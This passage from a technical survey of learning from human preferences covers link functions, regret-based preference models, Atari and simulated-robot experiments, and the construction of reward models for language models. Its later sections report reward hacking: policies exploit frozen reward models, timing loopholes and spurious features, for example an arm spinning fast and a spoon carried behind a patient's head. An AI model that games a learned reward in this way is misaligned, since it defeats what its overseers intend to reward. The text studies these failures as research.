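| The other link | 1 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.12 | The gamble |

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove the general point in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* If the link is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to determine even with perfect knowledge of every choice probability and of how the environment behaves. Two candidate links are enough to cause the problem. Their example uses preferences of 70%, 80% and 90.3%. (The two probabilities in their gamble are printed the wrong way round. The example works with 61% for the best outcome and 39% for the worst.)

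They also prove that the choices of an evaluator who never makes a mistake reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. If the evaluator always prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the answers perfectly, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between A and C is worth −0.25 under the first set and 0.25 under the second, while B is worth 0 under both, so again the data cannot show whether to gamble or take B. In the Bradley–Terry model, information about distance comes entirely from how often people give inconsistent answers.

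If every action had one certain outcome, a ranking of outcomes would be enough to pick the best action. The size of the differences in reward matters when a policy has to weigh a chance of something better against a chance of something worse. It also matters in language-model training, where a gain in reward has to exceed the added KL penalty.

Evaluators may waver for reasons other than a small difference in quality. Tiredness also moves the percentages toward 50%, and a habit of picking the longer answer without reading closely skews them to one side. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if each pair can have its own level of attention and its own default choice, any set of rewards can explain any set of choice probabilities. Even without default choices, the probabilities reveal only the order of the rewards. A preference of 73% could mean a reward gap of 1 with full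 attention or a gap of 2 with half as much attention. More data of the same kind or a larger reward model would not show which is correct.

### The case that RLHF is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning

Anyone who knows the rewards can predict the comparisons, but the comparisons do not fully reveal the rewards. It would be natural to expect a system that learns from comparisons to need more trial and error. Wang and colleagues show that under certain conditions it doesn't. They place a *preference-to-reward interface* between the evaluators and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

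1. The interface runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, $\tau_0$, as a fixed reference. It also starts with a set of candidates, namely every reward function that the reward model could represent.
2. The learning algorithm produces a trajectory $\tau$ and needs a reward for it.
3. The interface computes how much better $\tau$ is than $\tau_0$ under each remaining candidate. If the candidates nearly agree, it returns one of their values without consulting anybody.
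4. If they disagree, evaluators compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times. The interface turns the share of wins into a difference in reward by applying the link in reverse. With the logistic link, a share of 88% becomes a difference of 2.
5. The interface returns this difference as the reward and discards the candidates that fit the answers so far too poorly.

Every reward is measured relative to $\tau_0$. This subtracts the same amount from the return of each whole trajectory, so it does not affect which policy is best.

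Their Theorem 4 covers any learning algorithm that can tolerate small errors in its rewards. With the interface, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy using as many episodes in the environment as it would need with the true reward. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of human comparisons is at most proportional to

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

where $g$ is the error the algorithm can tolerate, $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link, and $d$ measures the complexity of the set of possible rewards. Roughly, $d$ is the number of times an unknown reward from that set could still surprise someone who had seen all its earlier values. For a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, it is about the number of features.

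The number of comparisons does not depend on how many trajectories the algorithm goes through. This is an advantage over asking people about every trajectory, which would also force training to stop and wait for each answer. Without a good existing dataset, learning the whole reward in advance requires somebody to first find the trajectories worth judging, and Wang and colleagues note that this can be at least as hard as the original learning problem. With the interface, the learning algorithm finds them as it explores.

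The theorem supports their conclusion that RLHF "may not be more difficult than standard RL" only if the link is known and nowhere too flat, the true reward is among the candidates, and evaluators answer according to that one reward.

### A link that is unknown or too flat

Even when the logistic link is correct, it becomes very flat for large differences in reward. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) gives the inverse of its smallest slope as $2 + e^{H} + e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the largest possible difference in reward between two trajectories. This inverse is about 22 for $H = 3$ and about 22,000 for $H = 10$. Theorem 4's bound on the number of comparisons grows with the square of the inverse, so it is about a million times larger for $H = 10$ than for $H = 3$.

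The reason is that lopsided comparisons give little information about how large the difference is. At a difference of 10, evaluators would have to make tens of thousands of comparisons to expect a single upset, and only the frequency of upsets distinguishes a difference of 10 from one of 11. The formula gives an upper limit, so the real number may be much smaller. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a better analysis could avoid the exponential growth.

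Their interface makes the problem worse by comparing every trajectory with a single random one, which a trained policy will beat nearly every time. Wu and Sun's algorithm compares the latest policy with the previous one and asks people only when plausible reward functions predict different answers. Their guarantee still depends on the slope of the link function.

Several recent methods try to avoid assuming a known link. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) fits the link along with the ratings, as an increasing piecewise-linear function. Having many items helps identify the link, because for every trio A, B and C, the same link must make the gap between A and C equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. With only three items, as in the gamble example, too many links meet this condition. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) leaves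 the link unrestricted and trains the policy directly, without estimating the reward separately.

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, instead ask evaluators which of two batches of trajectories is better on average. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's weights, then runs the old and new policies to produce one batch each. After several votes, it moves the weights in the direction of the change if the new policy won and in the opposite direction if it lost. The algorithm needs only the sign of the difference, so it works with any link that is smooth, symmetric, strictly increasing and not flat at zero. Zhang and Ying prove that the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer improve it, apart from an error that shrinks as the batches grow.

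Comparing batches of outcomes avoids the problem with the gamble. If evaluators compare single outcomes, they prefer the gamble's outcome to B with a probability of $0.6 \times 0.73 + 0.4 \times 0.12$, or 49%. This probability is the same under both links, although the gamble is the better choice under only one of them. Evaluators who see a large batch of the gamble's outcomes can consider how much better A is and how much worse C is. However, Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to average a large batch accurately.

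### A true reward outside the model's reach

In the proof of Theorem 4, the true reward always stays among the candidates, so any value they all agree on must be nearly right. If the true reward was never among them, they can agree on a wrong value. The interface would then return that value without asking anyone, because it asks only when the candidates disagree.

A larger set of candidates makes this less likely but raises $d$, and therefore the number of comparisons. For problems with a small table of $S$ situations and $A$ actions, Wang and colleagues find that the number of comparisons grows with $S^2A^2$. They give no such figure for the large neural networks that developers use as reward models, so we cannot use the theorem to work out how many comparisons a chatbot would need.

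The proof also requires repeated comparisons of the same pair to be independent. One person who answers the same question twenty times will probably repeat the first answer. Asking twenty people avoids this, but they may disagree because they want different things.

### Preferences that fit no reward

If A has a higher reward than B, and B has a higher reward than C, then A must have a higher reward than C. People's choices do not always follow this pattern. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Amos Tversky from 1969 in which people's preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A group's combined preferences can also form a cycle, even if each member's preferences are consistent.

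Suppose evaluators prefer output A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. No rewards can reproduce these percentages if the probability of preferring one output to another increases with the difference in their rewards. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons gives A the highest reward because A wins most often overall. Reinforcement learning would then train the policy to produce A every time, although evaluators prefer C to A 60% of the time.

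Wang and colleagues propose a different goal for such cases, the *von Neumann winner*. They treat the choice of a policy as a game between two players, in which each picks a policy and the evaluator decides whose trajectory is better. The von Neumann winner is a policy $\pi^*$, usually a random mixture, that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi^*,\, \tau' \sim \pi}\big[P(\tau \succ \tau')\big] \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

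In the example, the policy produces A one time in six, B one time in six and C four times in six. Against A, it wins 50% of the comparisons in which it produces A, 10% of those in which it produces B and 60% of those in which it produces C, for an overall win rate of 50%. Its overall win rate against B and against C is also 50%. C gets most of the weight because it beats A, which would otherwise dominate through its large margin over B.

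A von Neumann winner always exists. If a reward explains the preferences and each action always has the same outcome, the von Neumann winner is also the policy with the highest reward. When outcomes depend on chance, the two policies can differ. In the choice between B and the gamble, B is the von Neumann winner because it gets 51% of the votes, even if the gamble has the higher expected true reward.

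Finding the winner resembles the self-play that trained AlphaGo Zero, with a human judge in place of the rules of Go. Two copies of the learning algorithm each produce a trajectory, and the copy whose trajectory the evaluator prefers gets the reward. Wang and colleagues prove that this works with existing algorithms if the judgement depends only on the final situation, such as the state of a kitchen after a robot has cleaned it. But evaluators have to judge every pair of trajectories, so the human work grows with the amount of practice, and the method loses Theorem 4's main advantage. Wang and colleagues also give a more general algorithm for judgements of whole trajectories, and leave open whether the problem can be turned into ordinary reinforcement learning with a single learner.

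### Reward or regret

Evaluators may also be consistent but judge something other than the total reward in a segment. Knox and colleagues give the example of two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car about to crash escapes with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains damage, so its total reward is lower, but most people would still say that the second driver did better.

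Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which a segment falls short of the best possible play. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return available from situation $s$. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment that starts in $s_0$, ends in $s_k$ and earns a total reward $R$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \big(R + V^*(s_k)\big)$$

Suppose a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 5:

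| Clip | Best return at the start | Reward in the clip | Best return at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

A model based on total reward predicts that evaluators will choose the first clip 99% of the time. A model that uses regret in the same logistic formula predicts that they will almost always choose the second. The two models' predictions also differ whenever the reward comes only at the end, as in Go, because every clip from the middle of a game has a total reward of zero, however good or bad the moves are.

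To test the accounts, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and paid small costs along the way. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses mean that the two models typically assigned probabilities of 54% and 57% to the choices people made. The regret model did better, but neither predicted people's choices well. The players knew the dollar value of every event, which evaluators of a real task would not. Both models led to nearly optimal policies with enough comparisons, but the regret model did so more often when there were few.

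Comparisons can also reveal more when the evaluator judges by regret. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine which policies are best, even if the evaluator never makes a mistake. Such an evaluator prefers the better decision regardless of how it turned out, so their choice between a gamble and a safe option shows directly which has the higher expected reward.

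However, a person can only judge a segment's regret if they know, at least roughly, what the best play would have been. *SP3O* (2026) objects to this assumption and proposes an intermediate model that counts some of what will follow a segment but requires less knowledge from the evaluator. The objection matters because RLHF was meant for tasks that people can judge but not perform. Knox and Stone had relied on a similar assumption about the trainers in TAMER.

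Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found that regret can simplify training. They used a form of reinforcement learning that gives the policy a small bonus, weighted by $\eta$, for keeping its actions random. In that setting, the regret of an action under the best policy equals $-\eta \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, so an action with low regret is simply one the best policy is likely to take. Substituting this into the logistic formula gives a prediction that contains no reward at all:

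$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\Big( \eta \sum_t \gamma^t \big[\log \pi(a^1_t \mid s^1_t) - \log \pi(a^2_t \mid s^2_t)\big] \Big)$$

Developers can fit the policy to the comparisons directly, without training a reward model or running reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method for language models, is the special case of this approach in which the compared segments are single actions from the same starting point.

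On six simulated robot tasks, the method generally matched or beat a standard two-stage method when it had many comparisons per segment, and training from images took 10 hours instead of 16.5. A program that judged by regret made these comparisons, so the results test the algorithm, not whether people judge by regret. With human comparisons on four datasets, the results were mixed. The method scored 109 on one dataset, where competing methods scored 87 and 89, but 48 on another, where they scored 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the latter dataset followed fixed rules instead of judging by regret.

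Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that this formula leaves out part of the regret. It scores each action as if the best policy would take over afterwards, but a weaker policy may have produced the rest of the trajectory. When a promising first move leads to a poor result because of later mistakes, training may treat those mistakes as bad luck in the environment. Their method records which policy produced each segment and includes that policy's later mistakes in the score.

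Developers may still get a good policy if they assume that people judge by total reward when people really judge by regret. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) explains that the reward model then learns approximately the negative of regret, and that maximising this leads to an equivalent best policy. When an action's outcome is certain, its negative regret is $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, which is the true reward plus a shaping term with $V^*$ as the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that such a term never changes which policy is best. The unknown constant added to the reward at every step can still lead to a worse policy in tasks where episodes vary in length.

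When evaluators compare two complete chatbot answers to the same prompt, regret and total reward predict the same choices, because both answers have the same starting point and nothing follows either of them. The predictions can differ when people judge unfinished work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that readers judge a partial chain of reasoning by where it is likely to lead, which a sum of the rewards so far cannot capture.

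Researchers can also adapt the people instead of the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores ways to get evaluators to judge as the reward model assumes they do. When researchers replace people with a synthetic oracle, they have to choose which account of human preferences it follows, and many have it add up the rewards in each segment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids this in its simulations, on the grounds that such answers do not match human judgements.

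## Learned rewards tested against real scores in Atari and simulated robots

Games are a convenient place to test whether rewards inferred from comparisons are good enough to train on, because every game has a true score, unlike a task such as scrambling an egg. Researchers can hide the score from the system, train it on a learned reward, and then check the score to see how well it plays. They can also have a synthetic oracle answer the comparisons according to the hidden score. Comparing those results with results from human answers shows how much of any shortfall comes from the human answers.

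### Hiding the score

Christiano and colleagues ran this test on eight simulated robot tasks and the seven Atari games that DQN had learned. To keep the true reward from reaching the system through the screen, they first covered the score displayed in the Atari games with a black patch. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a driving game.

The end of an episode can also reveal the goal. If an episode stops whenever the robot falls over, the system gets a hint that falling matters, even if no one has judged a fall. Christiano and colleagues therefore let episodes continue after a robot fell, and hid lost lives and game endings from the Atari system. In most tasks they replaced the ending with a penalty in the true reward, which the system had to learn from comparisons like the rest of the reward. They also removed the robots' usual penalty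 for large torques, because people can't see torque in a video.

Most of the evaluators were contractors. They read a short description of the task, and for Atari they also played the game for five minutes. They then watched pairs of 1–2 second clips and picked the one in which better things happened, taking 3–5 seconds per pair. The instructions were quite specific. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and height broke ties. The experiments therefore tested whether comparisons could convey a goal the researchers had already put into words, and judging a task without such criteria is harder.

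### How close the learned rewards came

On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the synthetic oracle, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model also rewards behavior that usually comes before a high reward, a kind of shaping. Comparisons made by people ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, depending on the task. But each result with people comes from a single run, and one of the researchers judged the comparisons for two of the tasks.

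The Atari games were harder than the simulated robot tasks. With 3,300 comparisons answered by the oracle, agents matched or came close to those trained on the score in BeamRider and Pong. They approached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never reached it in Space Invaders and Breakout. When people made the comparisons, 5,500 per game often gave results about as good as 3,300 from the oracle. The experiments with people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time per task.

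In two tasks, human feedback worked better than the oracle's. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The programmed reward included a similar bonus, but it was less useful for learning. In Enduro, the score goes up when the player passes other cars, which a system that starts by acting at random hardly ever does. The evaluators rewarded any progress towards passing a car, so the system could learn before it had passed one. It also did better than the same algorithm trained on the true score. However, another algorithm, DQN, could already learn Enduro from the score about as well as the system trained on human feedback, so the evaluators were partly making up for an algorithm that explored poorly.

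In Q\*bert, by contrast, the system trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The player hops around a pyramid, changing the colour of its blocks, and Christiano and colleagues think that short clips of the game may be confusing to judge. In general, longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which this was no longer the case.

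### A backflip

These tasks all had a programmed reward, so nobody needed RLHF to solve them. Christiano and colleagues also taught Hopper to do backflips, for which there was no score. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, the Enduro system learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although it made mistakes when the background changed.

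The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the results by watching. That is weaker evidence than a score, but it comes from the kind of task the method was designed for.

### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the method to nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They included Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because a system that explores at random rarely finds any points in them. An expert game tester recorded three to nine games of each. The policy first imitated these recordings and then trained on a learned reward, using a version of DQN and up to 6,800 comparisons. In some runs, a program also paired early clips of the system's play with clips from the recordings and marked the recorded clips as better.

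The table shows average scores from runs with these automatic labels and the synthetic oracle, next to those from the same algorithm trained on the true score.

| Game | Demonstrator | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
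| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward outscored those trained on the true score in Pong and Private Eye and scored lower in the other seven games. Ibarz and colleagues describe the play in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, which imitation alone could not have achieved. The standard was not very high, though, since the demonstrator lost at Pong by eight points on average.

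Without demonstrations, the system made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. If every clip shows a character wandering without scoring, the evaluator has nothing useful to compare. Demonstrations bring the policy to parts of the game where comparisons are useful, and they typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They hurt performance in Enduro, because the system could easily outplay the person it was imitating.

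The precautions partly caused the collapse in Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues had also removed the endings of episodes, so running out of air brought only a small penalty, and the system gained more by staying underwater and shooting.

### Four sources of error

Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four possible reasons why a system trained on comparisons scores badly. The reward model may fit the comparisons poorly, or the policy may fail to maximise the learned reward. If the evaluators are human, they may also answer wrongly or have a goal that differs from the game's score.

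The researchers plotted the learned reward against the true one over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. A perfect reward model would put the points on a straight line, since comparisons leave only the reward's scale and an added constant undetermined. When the oracle answered the comparisons, the points for most games fell reasonably close to a line, especially over the longer stretches. The remaining problem was the size of rewards, which the oracle's error-free answers do not directly indicate.

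In Montezuma's Revenge, most of the gap between the learned-reward system and the demonstrator is due to poor optimisation rather than the learned reward. Even with the true score, the algorithm reached only 4,640 points, against the demonstrator's 33,220.

People gave mistaken answers in 5–10% of comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues had the oracle make mistakes at these rates, scores fell only a little in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are so rare in that game that few comparisons contain any, and a handful of wrong answers can outweigh those few.

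Evaluators in that game also marked clips in which the character died as worse, although the score has no penalty for dying, and the system learned to play passively. Ordinary RLHF has no score to compare against, so the evaluators' dislike of deaths would be part of the goal. In Pong and Breakout, evaluators gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, so the system could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart. This is a different kind of failure, because evaluators who rewarded hits did not want the system to drop the ball.

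Evaluators sometimes tried to help the system explore. They were told to judge only what happened in the clip, but the records show that they favoured clips in which the character seemed to be heading in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the system repeated the same fruitless behaviour because the learned reward was high there. Rewarding progress had worked for the Enduro evaluators, perhaps because getting closer to a car naturally leads to passing it, whereas a character in a maze can repeatedly walk towards a door without going through.

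### Why the comparisons have to continue during training

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, from an early policy's play. In Pong, the resulting system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same movements. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and without new comparisons as the policy changed, it could not learn the rest.

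A reward model from the end of training can fail too. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and used them to train new policies from scratch. Training this way was not significantly better than the normal procedure in any game. It was much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed. These reward models had learned from the oracle, so human mistakes did not cause these failures.

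Ibarz and colleagues trace the loopholes to imprecise timing. For example, if a reward model predicts a reward slightly before the event that earns the points, a policy may be able to stay just short of the event and collect the predicted reward repeatedly. In normal training, clips of this behaviour soon reach the evaluators, who mark them as worse, and the next update closes the loophole. This took time in the experiments with people, because new answers arrived about every six hours and the system took over a million steps in between. Even with continuing feedback, the score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, but the problem persisted only when the feedback stopped.

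A larger dataset does not necessarily solve this. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model for Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target. They used 52,326 error-free comparisons collected in advance, and the model predicted 96.6% of new comparisons correctly. But a policy trained on this model succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward. The arm folded up and spun very fast, and the reward model gave this behavior an average score of 45, compared with 3.4 for the policy that reached the target.

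The test comparisons came from the same kinds of trajectory as the training data, so they couldn't reveal the mistake. Tien and colleagues found that the reward model had picked up on joint speeds and angles that happened to accompany success, and that removing these inputs greatly improved the policy. In a feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings, so the reward model learned that moving it backwards was good. The robot then carried the spoon past the patient's face to behind the head. Christiano and colleagues, who collected comparisons during training, nearly matched the true reward on their version of Reacher with only 700 comparisons, although the two versions differ in what the reward model could observe.

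The same thing can happen when a general-purpose AI model supplies the reward. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a fixed vision-language model judged from images whether a simulated robot had assembled a nut. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

### What a few thousand comparisons amount to

The limit of one bit per comparison, or slightly more if ties count as a third answer, falls when evaluators make mistakes. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of answers are wrong at random, each answer conveys at most

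$$1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits, which is about 0.53 for $\epsilon = 0.1$. The 6,800 comparisons in the largest experiments by Ibarz and colleagues therefore carried between about 3,600 and 6,800 bits, less than a kilobyte.

A system trained on the score reads it at each of 50 million steps, though most readings are zero. If points arrive at one step in a hundred, the average reading carries about 0.08 bits, for a total of about 4 million bits. That is roughly 600 times as much as the 6,800 comparisons can carry, even if every answer is right. Each comparison shows two clips of 25 steps, so together they cover at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the total.

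So little information can be enough because the comparisons only have to convey what matters, for example that passing cars is good and crashing is bad. The system learns how to pass cars through practice, and the reward model provides a reward at each of the 50 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a system that could read the true score at only 1% of steps, with no reward model for the other steps, would do very badly.

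Using fewer comparisons cuts labour costs in proportion. Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 comparisons an hour, so 6,800 take about nine hours. Covering all 50 million steps would take a million comparisons, or about 1,300 hours per game. For their own Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that labour cost about $36, for five hours at the US minimum wage, and computing about $25. They concluded that cutting comparisons much further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost nearly as much as labour.

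### Benchmarks since 2018

Asking people is still slow when a researcher wants to try dozens of variations, so most later work has relied on synthetic oracles. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) made these oracles more like people. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, and one gives more weight to the end of a clip. Others skip a pair when neither clip is good, or declare a tie when the two are close. On four simulated robot tasks, the two leading algorithms did well when the answers were correct and often poorly when some were wrong. An error rate that had done little harm in most Atari games could thus be a serious problem for robots. On the hardest walking task, training worked better with oracles that skipped pairs or declared ties than with one that always picked a winner.

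Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, went back to people and hired about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories and never practises. For each of five Atari games they collected 2,000 comparisons:

| Game | True score | Synthetic oracle | Crowdworkers |
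|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78 | 62 | 65 |
| Breakout | 80 | 3 | 34 |
| Enduro | 197 | 190 | 192 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Q\*bert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

Agents trained on crowdworkers' labels matched those trained on the true score in Q\*bert, where human feedback had failed in 2017, but fell well short in Breakout. Yuan and colleagues stress that human labels beat the oracle's in every game, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. The choice of learning algorithm often mattered more than who supplied the labels. On nine simulated walking and running tasks, one algorithm averaged 82 with the true reward and 73 with crowdworkers' labels, while another fell from 78 to 50.

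Recorded data also made benchmark scores a poor measure of whether a learned reward was any good. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that many algorithms still did surprisingly well when every reward in popular datasets was replaced with zero or with the average. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so if the recordings come from experts, the policy will be good whatever the reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that even wrong rewards can produce good policies when the longer recordings tend to be the better ones.

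In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by filling 95% of their robot recordings with mostly random actions. They tested a reward learned from only ten comparisons against three controls: zero rewards, random rewards and the true reward with its sign reversed. On a sweeping task, the learned reward scored 78.5 and the best control scored 29. But on a pushing task, the learned reward scored 59.1 and zero rewards scored 57.5, so the ten comparisons had contributed almost nothing there. With 100 comparisons, the pushing score rose to 84. Yang and colleagues also had 15 people make 50 comparisons each for five Atari games. Their method beat four others that learn from comparisons, but they did not report a result for training on the true score.

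Synthetic oracles remain the norm in 2026. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) imitates human error by altering 16% or 28% of the oracle's answers. The human datasets in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) contain only 100 to 200 comparisons per task. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares oracle and human feedback directly. Across seven robot datasets, the same method averaged 78.6 with an oracle and 75.5 with people. Most of the difference came from a two-legged walker, which scored 108 with the oracle and 91 with people on one dataset.

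## Replacing text metrics with learned rewards in language models

Language models had measures that a program could compute, though none was as good as a game's score. Developers trained summarisers, for example, to raise the *likelihood* of human-written summaries, which means giving a higher probability to each next word the person had written. They then graded each model-written summary by how many words it shared with the human-written one.

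Likelihood is a rough guide to quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that likelihood does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. Training on likelihood also pushes the model to imitate every summary in the dataset, including the bad ones.

### Word overlap as a score

ROUGE is the usual measure of overlap between a summary and a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts the words they share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. For example, the reference "The council rejected the plan to close the library" has nine words and eight pairs.

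| Summary | Shared words | Shared pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The council approved the plan to close the library | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 |
| Councillors voted to keep the library open | 3 of 9 | 1 of 8 |

The first summary is false and the second is true, yet the first scores far higher on both counts.

A program can calculate ROUGE for millions of summaries, so researchers had also used it as a reward, along with BLEU, a similar measure for translation. Paulus and colleagues warned in 2017 that reinforcement learning on a single measure such as ROUGE can make a model worse. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues cited this warning in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and wanted a reward based on people's judgement of the text instead.

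### Building a reward model out of a language model

Training usually starts with a language model that has learned to imitate good answers. This model becomes the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and a copy of it becomes the reward model. Inside a language model, a large network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$, and a final layer turns $h$ into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers remove the final layer of the copy and put a single set of weights $u$ in its place, so that the output is one number:

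$$\hat r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

The reward model therefore starts with what the language model has learned about text, and needs the comparisons only to learn what people prefer. It learns from them with the same Bradley–Terry loss used for Atari. Because comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average.

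In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward

$$R(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second term, averaged over the policy's own answers, is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so this is the usual objective, $\mathbb{E}[\hat r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. The early systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

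Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied and similar to the text on which the reward model is reliable. In their first tasks it was also part of the goal, because they asked evaluators to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. When they removed the penalty and trained for positive sentiment, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

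### How the setting differs from a game

If each token is a move, the reward model gives one score at the end of the answer, much as AlphaGo Zero received one at the end of a game. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this a bandit environment, a term taken from slot machines, because the episode ends after one answer.

Each token a language model writes is added to the end of the text, so the model doesn't have to learn what its actions do, as an Atari system must. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes these dynamics as deterministic and known. A developer can therefore generate any number of answers to the same prompt without a simulator or a robot.

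The rules of Go are just as predictable, but the learner has an opponent who improves along with it. A language model in this kind of training has no opponent, so developers have to find prompts of the right difficulty themselves. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on maths problems in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They had to skip about half of the problems in each batch because the model had got all of its attempts right or all of them wrong, which left nothing to compare.

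The starting point differs even more, because a language model already writes fluent text before it receives any reward, while AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. AlphaStar is the closest match among the game systems because it also started from imitation and trained under a KL penalty. In language, though, the penalty also keeps the model close to text on which the learned reward is reliable. AlphaStar's penalty didn't have this role, since its win signal stayed correct however far its play moved from human play.

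### Summarisers that copied

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Their evaluators chose the best of four texts, so that each prompt they read would yield more information. An earlier version asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted during training as evaluators got used to the changing policy's output.

In two of the tasks, the model continued a book excerpt in either a positive or a vividly descriptive style. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, evaluators preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model on the output of a classifier that recognised positive Amazon reviews. Evaluators preferred the model trained on human comparisons 77% of the time, so the classifier was a poor substitute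 for human judgments of positive style.

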